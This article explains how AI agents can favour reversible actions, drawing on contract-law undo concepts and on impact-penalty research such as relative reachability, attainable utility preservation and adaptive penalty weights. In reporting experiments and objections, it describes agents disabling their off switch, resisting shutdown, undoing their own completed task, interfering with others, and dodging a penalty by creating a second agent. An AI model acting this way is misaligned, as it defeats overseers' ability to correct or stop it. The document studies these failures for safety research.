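# AI agents that prefer reversible actions, and what cooling-off law teaches about undo

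## What makes an agent's action reversible

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a user's behalf over several steps. A tool is a function that the underlying language model can call, for example to read a calendar, send an email or charge a card. If a chatbot drafts a bad email, the user can discard the draft, but an agent with an email tool may already have sent it, and the user then needs a way to undo that action.

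Most of the tools that developers install for agents now change things rather than read or analyse them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used download counts for a subset as a rough measure of use. Over that period, "action" tools, which edit files, send messages or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Downloads are a poor proxy for how often agents call a tool, since one download may lead to a brief trial or months of use, but the trend towards action tools is fairly clear.

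*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguishes "protected" actions, which a database system can and must undo if a job fails partway, from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo. Once a job has gone through, the remedy for a mistake is a compensating transaction, such as a second payment from an employer who underpaid someone. Gray traced the idea of a transaction to contract law. For over fifty years, consumer law has given people ways to cancel purchases they regret. The argument that this experience carries over to software that acts for people rests on analogy and has not been tested.

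### A work trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a two-day visit to a partner company in Lisbon. The agent tidies a folder she shares with her team, books a flight and emails her host.

In the folder, the agent moves last year's itineraries into an archive. This action is restorable, which means the agent or the user can return everything to exactly how it was, in this case by moving the itineraries back.

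The flight costs €240, and the airline will cancel it for a €20 fee. Cancelling would leave the user €20 poorer than when she started, but the fee is known and small. The booking is a compensable action, meaning that a further step can make up for its effects with a known, limited loss.

An action is irreversible when no later step can either restore the earlier state or make good the effects. Revealing a secret is a clear example. Suppose an agent emails a traveller's host to say when the traveller will land, and adds from her calendar that she will spend the second afternoon with the host's main competitor. She had not wanted the host to know. She can apologise, and the mail system may even let her delete the message, but the host has already read it.

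Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists it as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into five classes, counts any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Much of the disagreement depends on which effect of the email is being considered. If the email gives the wrong landing time, a correction an hour later probably fixes everything that matters, but a correction can't undo revealing the meeting with the competitor. Because the same tool can have either effect, classifying the tool alone does little to establish whether a particular email can be remedied. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action with several effects by the least recoverable one, which makes the Lisbon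 email irreversible.

An agent may need to undo its actions even if it made no mistake, because the user may change her mind halfway through and ask for a different week. Zhai and colleagues argue that what the agent can then do for her depends on what it has already done to the world. The system can restore the agent's working memory by cutting the conversation back to an earlier point. Restoring the archived files takes one more step, and undoing the flight booking costs the fee. If a finished action conflicts with the new request and no compensating action exists, even a cleverer planner can't meet the request in full.

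### What undoing depends on

In automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, researchers define reversibility relative to a set of situations. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) defines an action *a* as uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if one fixed sequence of actions π undoes it from every state *s* in *S* where *a* is possible. Formally, π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*, where *a*[*s*] is the state that results from taking *a* in *s*. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on which states *S* includes. For example, moving an itinerary into the archive is reversible over all the states in which the archive holds no file of that name. If *S* also includes states in which the move overwrites an existing file, the action is not reversible over *S*, because moving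 the itinerary back does not restore the overwritten file.

Waghmare and Sufi give three practical conditions for exact restoration when agents work with real tools. There must be a full record of the earlier state, someone must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A detailed log can meet the first condition even when the agent has no permission to change anything back.

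Suppose the team keeps its folder on Microsoft's SharePoint, and the agent had deleted the old itineraries instead of moving them. SharePoint retains deleted items for 93 days from the original deletion, according to Microsoft's *Restore items in the recycle bin that were deleted from SharePoint*. During that time the user can restore a file from the site's recycle bin. If someone deletes it from that bin too, it moves to a second bin, which only people with administrator or owner permissions can use, according to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*. A user without those permissions then has to ask someone who has them to restore the file. After day 93 the file is gone unless somebody kept another copy.

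Whether an action is reversible can depend on what the software saved beforehand, which the action's name does not indicate. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held half-written text and then reopened them with the browser's own restore command. Chromium and Firefox restored all the unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari restored none of it. All three lost text in a rich-text editor. When the page itself had saved a local copy at every keystroke, the full text came back in all three. Closing a tab was therefore reversible on one page and destructive on another. The results do not rank the browsers, because their set-ups differed in several respects.

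The cost of undoing an action can change over time, as can whether it can be undone at all. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) model a shopping agent for which cancelling an order costs 1 unit before the goods ship and returning them costs 10 units afterwards. Getting back to the exact earlier position, with the item in the basket, costs 2 units more in each case (3 before shipping and 12 after), because the agent must also search for the item and add it again. Those figures assume that the item is still in stock. If adding it can fail, the agent may have to search and try again any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the cheapest route back, which may fail, from a guaranteed route with a bounded cost. Similarly, the €20 fee for the Lisbon ticket gets the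 user out of the booking but does not guarantee her the same seat at the same fare if she wants it again next week.

Users should not always want the exact earlier state back, because other people may have kept working after the agent acted. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file, a second person edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to reverse the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file wiped out the second person's work in all eight cases. A merge that compared the saved copy with the later versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both were on the same line.

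A backup cannot reverse an action's effects on people outside the system. If the agent had moved a confidential salary list into the shared folder, moving it out again would restore the folder, but a colleague who had already opened the list would still know what was in it.

### Reversibility and severity

An action that looks reversible can still cause harm. Suppose the agent reserves four refundable hotel rooms in Lisbon so that the user can choose between them. The deposits use up her credit limit, her rent payment fails, and the refunds arrive ten days later. In hindsight, it is fair to say that the failed payment makes the reservations worse than compensable, but at the moment of booking the agent can see the hotels' refund terms and probably knows nothing about the rent. Conversely, a message reading "Thanks, see you on Tuesday" is harmless, though it is as permanent as the email about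 the competitor.

Researchers who measure reversibility mostly accept this. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe how the field moved from treating reversibility as a yes-or-no property to treating it as a matter of degree. Their own system scores each proposed action from 0 to 1, and they state that the score measures recoverability, "not overall action safety or user authorization". An agent that ranked its options by this score alone would choose wiping a backed-up customer database during working hours over sending a thank-you note, because the database can be restored and the note can't be unsent.

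### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude label each one from the surrounding context and checked the labels against internal data where they could. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, though Anthropic found that Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none.

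The 0.8% figure covers one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude could not tell live actions from tests. It is a share of calls rather than tasks, so a coding agent that edits a file forty times and then sends one email contributes forty recoverable calls and one irreversible one. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work, so the share could well rise as agents spread into other fields. The share of available tools that are irreversible is a separate measure. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue labels 115 of its 536 agent tools irreversible, or about 21%.

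In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% comes to roughly 8,000 actions. A service handling a million calls a day at that rate would take 8,000 irreversible actions daily, and if 1% of those were mistakes, 80 mistakes a day could not be undone. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a fifty-call task would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one irreversible action. The independence assumption is crude, since irreversible calls presumably cluster in certain kinds of work. Many will also be trivial. For example, Claude gave a group of calls that sent meeting reminders an average risk of 1.7 on a ten-point scale.

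Stein also worries about scale. A human assistant who misreads an instruction spoils one trip, but many agents run on the same few language models, so a fault in one widely used model reaches every agent built on it and can cause many errors at once.

### Terms from contract law

The law allows more ways to undo a contract than Gray described. In his account, the parties can annul a contract only if it was illegal in the first place, and undoing any other contract requires a compensating transaction.

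Rescission undoes a contract by having each side return what it received, such as the goods and the money in a sale. The law then treats the two sides as if they had never agreed. A common ground for rescission is that one side misled the other, though some statutes allow it without any wrongdoing. Like restoration, it aims to return things to how they were, but goods wear out and prices change, so a court may have to order a payment to make up the difference.

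A right of withdrawal is a consumer's legal right to leave a contract within a set time without giving a reason. If the user has this right when she orders a suitcase online for the Lisbon trip, she can change her mind without showing that the suitcase is faulty or that the seller lied. She may have to pay the return postage, which makes withdrawal more like compensation at a known cost.

A cooling-off period is the time during which a consumer can use a right of withdrawal or rescission. It starts at an event that the law specifies, such as the signing of the contract or the delivery of the goods, and when it ends the ordinary rules of contract apply. The closest equivalent in an agent system is an undo window, a period in which someone can still stop or reverse the agent's action. Unlike a cooling-off period, which usually protects people from their own decisions, an undo window would protect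 the user from a decision the agent made for her.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the technical work on agents that avoid irreversible acts comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A state is the situation at a given moment, including which files are in the folder, whether there is a ticket, and what the host knows. An action takes the agent from one state to another, and chance sometimes affects which state comes next. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and the designer chooses what earns it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

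The Q-value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. It is the expected value of *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the flight example, with invented figures and γ set to 1, the visit is worth 500 if it goes ahead. The agent can buy a €240 ticket, which it can cancel for €20, or a €200 ticket with no refund. If there is a 20% chance that the host will call off the visit, the refundable ticket has a Q-value of 0.8 × 260 − 0.2 × 20 = 204, and the non-refundable one has 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 200 = 200. At a 10% chance, the non-refundable ticket has the higher value, 250 compared with 232. An agent that simply maximises reward will therefore pay for the option to cancel when that option is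 worth the extra price.

But it will do so only for things the reward covers. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for a completed booking and forgets the shared folder. Permanently deleting the team's itineraries then has the same Q-value as archiving them, and a higher one if deletion saves a step that the designer penalizes.

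## Penalising an agent for closing off options

If an agent deletes the team's itineraries, its designer can add a penalty for deleting itineraries. She will then want another for overwriting the calendar, another for using up the credit limit, and so on for everything else the agent should leave alone. In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a closely related difficulty called the frame problem, which is the problem of specifying everything an action leaves unchanged. An impact penalty replaces the list of separate penalties with a general one. It reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes what remains possible, so the designer doesn't have to specify in advance which changes would be bad.

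Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a penalty into two choices. The designer needs a baseline, which is the state of affairs with which she compares the agent's effect, and a deviation measure *d*, which turns the difference into a number. If *s* is the state the agent has reached and *s*′ is the baseline state, the agent's reward for the step becomes

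*r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The method subtracts a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible actions because some tasks require such actions. A robot carrying a box across a room can walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban would rule out the omelette however much the user wanted it. With a suitable β, the penalty is large enough that the robot walks around the vase but small enough that it still makes the omelette.

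### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the highest expected value of γ^*N* that any policy achieves

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*. If *y* is three steps away and γ is 0.99, reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If the agent can never get to *y*, it is 0. Setting γ to 1 ignores travel time and leaves only the chance of ever arriving.

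The simplest deviation measure is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that it gives every irreversible action, large or small, the maximum penalty of 1. An agent that has to email the host, which is already irreversible, would get no extra penalty for permanently deleting the itineraries as well.

Relative reachability is an impact penalty on making states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. For every state *x* in the set of all states *S*, the designer takes the reachability from the baseline minus the reachability from where the agent is now, counts a gain as zero, and averages the results:

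*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(0, *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*))

Suppose the shared folder holds three itineraries, each either available or gone, and nothing else matters. That makes eight states. With all three files available and γ set to 1, the agent can reach all eight, since it can delete any combination. Permanently deleting one file leaves it able to reach only the four states in which that file is gone, so the penalty is 0.5, the fraction of states lost. Deleting two files brings the penalty to 0.75 and deleting all three brings it to 0.875, whereas the simpler measure gives 1 in every case. Archiving a file incurs no penalty here, because the agent can move it back.

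In this example, the second deletion adds only 0.25 to the penalty and the third only 0.125, although the team may well miss the third file as much as the first. The additions shrink because every state has equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. When γ is below 1, the penalty also covers reversible changes that lengthen the route to other states. For example, if γ is 0.99 and a state that was one step away is now three steps away, its reachability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, and the penalty includes that 0.02 loss.

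### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. It is an impact penalty on changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Each has its own Q-value, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), which assumes that the agent pursues that goal after taking action *a*. They compare this with the Q-value of a "no-op", an action that does nothing:

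Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, no-op)|

The size of a Q-value depends on arbitrary choices of units, so they divide the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of the no-op values. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where λ does the same job as β above. The auxiliary goals need not include what the designer really wants, and in their experiments they drew them at random. They reason that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others. Spilt paint in a factory, for example, obstructs every goal that needs a clean floor.

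Suppose the booking agent has two auxiliary goals, keeping the team's files in order and making a trip to Madrid in the same week. If it does nothing, it can achieve 10 on each. A non-refundable ticket to Lisbon earns a task reward of 5 but lowers the achievable score on the Madrid goal to 4, because the money is spent. A refundable ticket earns 4 and leaves the Madrid score at 9. The scale is the sum of the two scores achievable by doing nothing, 10 + 10 = 20.

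| Action | Task reward | Other goals | Penalty | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | (10, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Non-refundable ticket | 5 | (10, 4) | 6 | 5 − 0.30λ |
| Refundable ticket | 4 | (10, 9) | 1 | 4 − 0.05λ |

At λ = 4 both tickets are worth 3.8. Above 4 the agent prefers the refundable one, and once λ reaches 80, buying either ticket is no better than doing nothing. When the agent chooses the refundable ticket, it accepts a lower task reward to keep its options open, although Madrid was not part of its task. The penalty is therefore a crude stand-in for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The threshold of 4 depends on the units of the task reward. If the designer divided both task rewards by five, the agent would switch at λ = 0.8.

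AUP penalises gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If an agent expects its operator to turn it off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch therefore raises all of its auxiliary Q-values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would miss this increase, but AUP uses the absolute value of the change and so imposes a large penalty. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts being shut down without having a reason to shut itself down. The same term would discourage a booking agent from granting itself administrator rights that its task doesn't need. The drawback, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, is that it also discourages improvements. An agent that set up a backup for the folder would be penalised for making many goals easier to achieve.

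Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP, one that has an auxiliary goal for each state and counts only losses. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) also formally link AUP to reversibility. They prove that if an agent can certainly travel between two states in at most *k* steps each way, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, then any goal's best attainable value differs between the states by at most (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.97, this limit is 1 when *k* is 1 and about 8.8 when *k* is 10, out of a possible 33. An action that the agent can quickly reverse therefore gets only a small penalty, whichever auxiliary goals the designer picks.

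### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline is the state the agent started in. Methods that train a "reset policy" to return an agent to its starting state use this baseline too. It works if only the agent changes the world. But if a colleague deletes one of her own old files while the agent is booking the flight, the folder no longer matches its starting state, and the agent could have avoided the penalty by stopping her. Researchers call this kind of behaviour interference. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where an agent lowers its penalty by taking a dish off the belt before a hungry customer can eat it.

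Under the inaction baseline, the designer compares the present state with the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has nothing to gain by interfering. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good that its task achieved. Suppose an automatic clean-up is due to delete a contract tonight and the user asks the agent to save it. The agent moves the contract to safety and collects its reward. From then on, it is penalised at every step because the contract would be gone if it had done nothing. It can end the penalty by putting the contract back for the clean-up to delete.

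The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the contract, at the moment it earns the reward, and after that the baseline includes the rescued contract. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules an email for nine tomorrow morning, nothing outside the mail system has changed yet. By nine, the email will go out whether or not the agent does anything more, so comparing present states misses the email's effect. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what follows with and without the action and compares the results. This requires a model that predicts the consequences reasonably well.

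Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. A rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, and the agent is penalised then. One step later the door is already open, so doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The agent therefore has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline instead assumes that the agent did nothing from the start, so the vase stays intact in the comparison and the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

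The same conflict arises with the four refundable hotel rooms in Lisbon. Once the user has chosen one, a good agent cancels the other three. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to cancel them, and AUP can even penalise it for doing so, because cancelling frees credit for other goals. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to cancel the three spare rooms, but also a reason to cancel the chosen room after collecting the reward for booking it.

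### The early tests

Researchers first tried these penalties between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. Gridworlds are so simple that it is easy to see which design choice causes which behaviour, but the results are weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

Krakovna and colleagues scored each combination of baseline and deviation measure from 0 (the undesired behaviour) to 1 (the best possible), averaging over 20 runs. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding relative reachability or the AUP measure with the starting-state baseline was worse than having no penalty, lowering the score to 0 because the agent took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the score was close to 1. In a second world, where the agent had to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, relative reachability with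 γ below 1 and the inaction baseline scored 0, because the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevented this behaviour.

In the third test world, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved. The simple measure, based on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed with every baseline because both pushes were strictly irreversible and so received the same penalty. Relative reachability and AUP both led the agent to take the longer route.

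These scores probably overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Designers in practice don't have such a measure, and they would have little need for an impact penalty if they did.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, varying one feature of it at a time. They gave each agent 1 point for finishing its task and secretly deducted 2 points if it caused the side effect.

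| Agent | Wedging the box | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Undoing the rescue | Interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
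| AUP, counting losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The full version passed all five tests, but only when the agent had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the off switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so the two options looked nearly the same. With the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty in a simple version of the problem is 1 when it should be 250. They also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, which suggests that those two choices mattered more than the move from states to goals.

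Five random auxiliary goals were enough for good results in the box world. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished, because reaching the goal square ended the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. Finishing therefore earned a reward of 1 − λ, which is negative.

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues produces a similar penalty. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, so they add a reward for being able to complete a future task, chosen at random from all possible goal states. On its own, this reward also encourages the agent to interfere, for example by stopping someone from eating sushi, since leaving it uneaten keeps more future tasks possible. To prevent this, they add an imaginary second agent that starts the future task from the baseline state, and give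 the reward only once both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the imaginary one *n*′, the future task is worth γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. With γ = 0.9, *n* = 3 and *n*′ = 2, the agent gets 0.729 instead of a possible 0.81, and the difference of 0.081 equals the relative reachability penalty.

This method provably gives an agent no incentive to interfere in deterministic environments. In gridworld experiments, it avoided both interference and side effects, while simply rewarding reversibility failed whenever the task required an irreversible action.

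All of this work depended on worlds with few enough states to list. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and even a folder of 100 files, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰ states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, move and die. They judged that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

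A year later, Turner and colleagues got AUP to work in SafeLife, a game whose levels each have billions of possible states. An agent that takes the direct route through a level often destroys fragile green patterns that its reward ignores. They used a single auxiliary goal. To create it, they trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, then treated that number as a reward. They compared AUP with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm, run without a penalty.

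On the task with random new cells, which looked like the hardest of the four, AUP caused 39% of PPO's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. It caused 28% of PPO's side effects on an easier building task and 63% on a version with more green cells, where it also earned less reward than PPO. On a task of removing red cells, AUP cut side effects by only a quarter. When the world was static, a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting layout often protected the green cells better than AUP. However, the agent earned less reward with this penalty, and usually none on the task with random new cells.

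Most of these scores come from the levels the agents had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO. The results were again sensitive to the weight λ. The agents did well when λ rose to 0.1 during training, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a blog post about the SafeLife paper, Turner was excited that AUP had scaled up but "somewhat pessimistic" about directly penalising the impact of very general AI. He later added a warning that the post wrongly treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. He had come to think that rewards shape what a network learns during training but don't necessarily make it pursue reward. If he is right, training with an AUP penalty does not guarantee that an agent will keep preserving options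 in unfamiliar situations.

### Objections and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) collects the main difficulties. One is that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, it crashes, and an agent that compares the effects of its actions with those of a crash can justify very harmful actions. Experts can address this by writing a safe default policy, such as staying in lane, to use as the comparison instead. The problem matters less for an assistant that books travel or sorts files, because pausing is usually harmless, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

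Lindner and colleagues think neither inaction baseline handles offsetting well, because one permits bad offsetting and the other rules out good offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every moment its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear finished state, that a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to separate the effects of completing the task, which the agent should leave alone, from disturbances along the way, which it should put right. In the hotel example, the chosen room falls in the first group and the three spare rooms in the second. The idea is attractive, but it requires a correct causal model, and they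 leave open how to handle tasks without a distinct goal state.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, offer a more modest compromise, in which the agent could plan several steps at a time and compare the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. It would then tidy up after itself within the plan, for example by closing the door before it leaves, but would have no reason to reverse something it did last month. That seems right for practical purposes, since other people will have built on last month's change and reversing it could harm them. The agent could still undo the task's benefits before the plan ends, and could still ignore harm that appears afterwards.

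Penalties also run into trouble in chaotic environments, where almost any action leads to a very different future. If moving a chair eventually changes the weather, every action looks drastic, and the penalty either stops the agent from acting or is too weak to matter. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than two specific futures, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. The weather in a year's time is about equally uncertain whether or not the agent moves the chair, so moving it no longer looks drastic.

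The hardest objection to answer is probably that the penalty ignores values. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It could choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No setting of λ fixes this, because the penalty measures the wrong thing. A designer can put her values into AUP's auxiliary goals or the weights of relative reachability, but then she has to specify what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Naiff and Goel answer that people who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is a big change, so impact could be easier to learn from human judgements than values are. That is plausible for demolishing a building, but less convincing for an email that mentions a meeting with a competitor, which looks trivial to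 anyone who doesn't know the business.

The email shows another limit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. Telling the host about the competitor hardly affects which goals the agent can pursue, so AUP would penalise this only slightly unless one of the auxiliary goals happened to depend on the secret. Conversely, if only an administrator can restore a deleted file, the penalty treats the file as lost, even though the user could get it back with one request. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent avoids a penalty on gaining power by creating a second agent that the penalty doesn't cover. They also point out that the agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world, so errors in that model make the penalty wrong.

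Lastly, the designer has to choose λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent is useful. Lindner and colleagues object that the range of values that are both safe and useful may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could skip over it. The range is wide in the worked example, from 4 to 80, but in SafeLife a tenfold increase from the default setting stopped the agent moving. The designer also has to recognise when she has lowered λ too far, which is difficult if the harm takes months to appear. Lindner and colleagues also suggest having the agent ask a person for guidance when the penalty is high, which avoids part of the problem.

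### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

A booking agent built on a language model does not come with Q-values for a list of other goals, and nobody can enumerate the states of a real inbox. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP and drop these requirements. In place of Q-values they allow any function that gives an action a score, such as a smaller language model with instructions to look for dishonesty. They call these functions overseers. If *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, *a*₀ is a cautious default action and *U* is the agent's own estimate of how useful an action is, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

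*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The overseers need not agree about what the agent should do. Their scores only have to change when an action departs from the default in a way that matters. There is no division by a scale, because λ is no longer fixed. After each action the system records a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

where α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Each safe step lowers it by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to work off one failure, which makes one failure in 20 steps, or 5%.

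The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over *n* steps, λ changes by η times the total loss minus η*n*α, so the average loss equals α plus the change in λ divided by η*n*. The average can stay well above α only if λ keeps rising, and λ can't rise indefinitely. Above some level, which Overman and Bayati write as λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the default action. They assume that the default causes no loss, so λ then falls again. If λ starts at λ₀, the result is

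average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. The last term can shrink slowly, as it does in the booking example. Without the division by 20, the agent switches to the refundable ticket at λ = 0.2 and to doing nothing at λ = 4, so λ̄ is 4. Starting from 0 with η = 0.5, the last term is 9/*n*. The average loss is therefore only guaranteed to be at most 14% after 100 steps and at most 5.9% after 1,000.

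Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each option for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps.

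| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets. At the loosest setting, restraint didn't reduce the reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet also judged which options were violations, so the results show that the method can hold a measured rate near a target, but whether that rate matches real misconduct depends on Sonnet's judgement.

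Overman and Bayati compared ordinary AUP, which has a fixed λ, with a version whose λ is adjustable. In their gridworld, an agent crossed a field where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The two versions caused harm at nearly the same rate, 22.5% of steps with a fixed λ and 22.9% with an adjustable one, but the adjustable version earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. In one winter sequence, the agent with a fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The adjustable agent explored nearly twice as many squares but harmed more animals.

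The method controls the average rate of harm and cannot prevent a single permanent loss, which is a serious limitation for irreversible actions. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with α at 1% can cause about 100 failures and stay within its target. That may be acceptable if each failure affects a file that the user can restore. If one of them reveals a secret, the safe steps that follow bring λ back down, but the host that received the secret still has it. The update also requires the loss to be observed, and a user may never learn that a secret has spread. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

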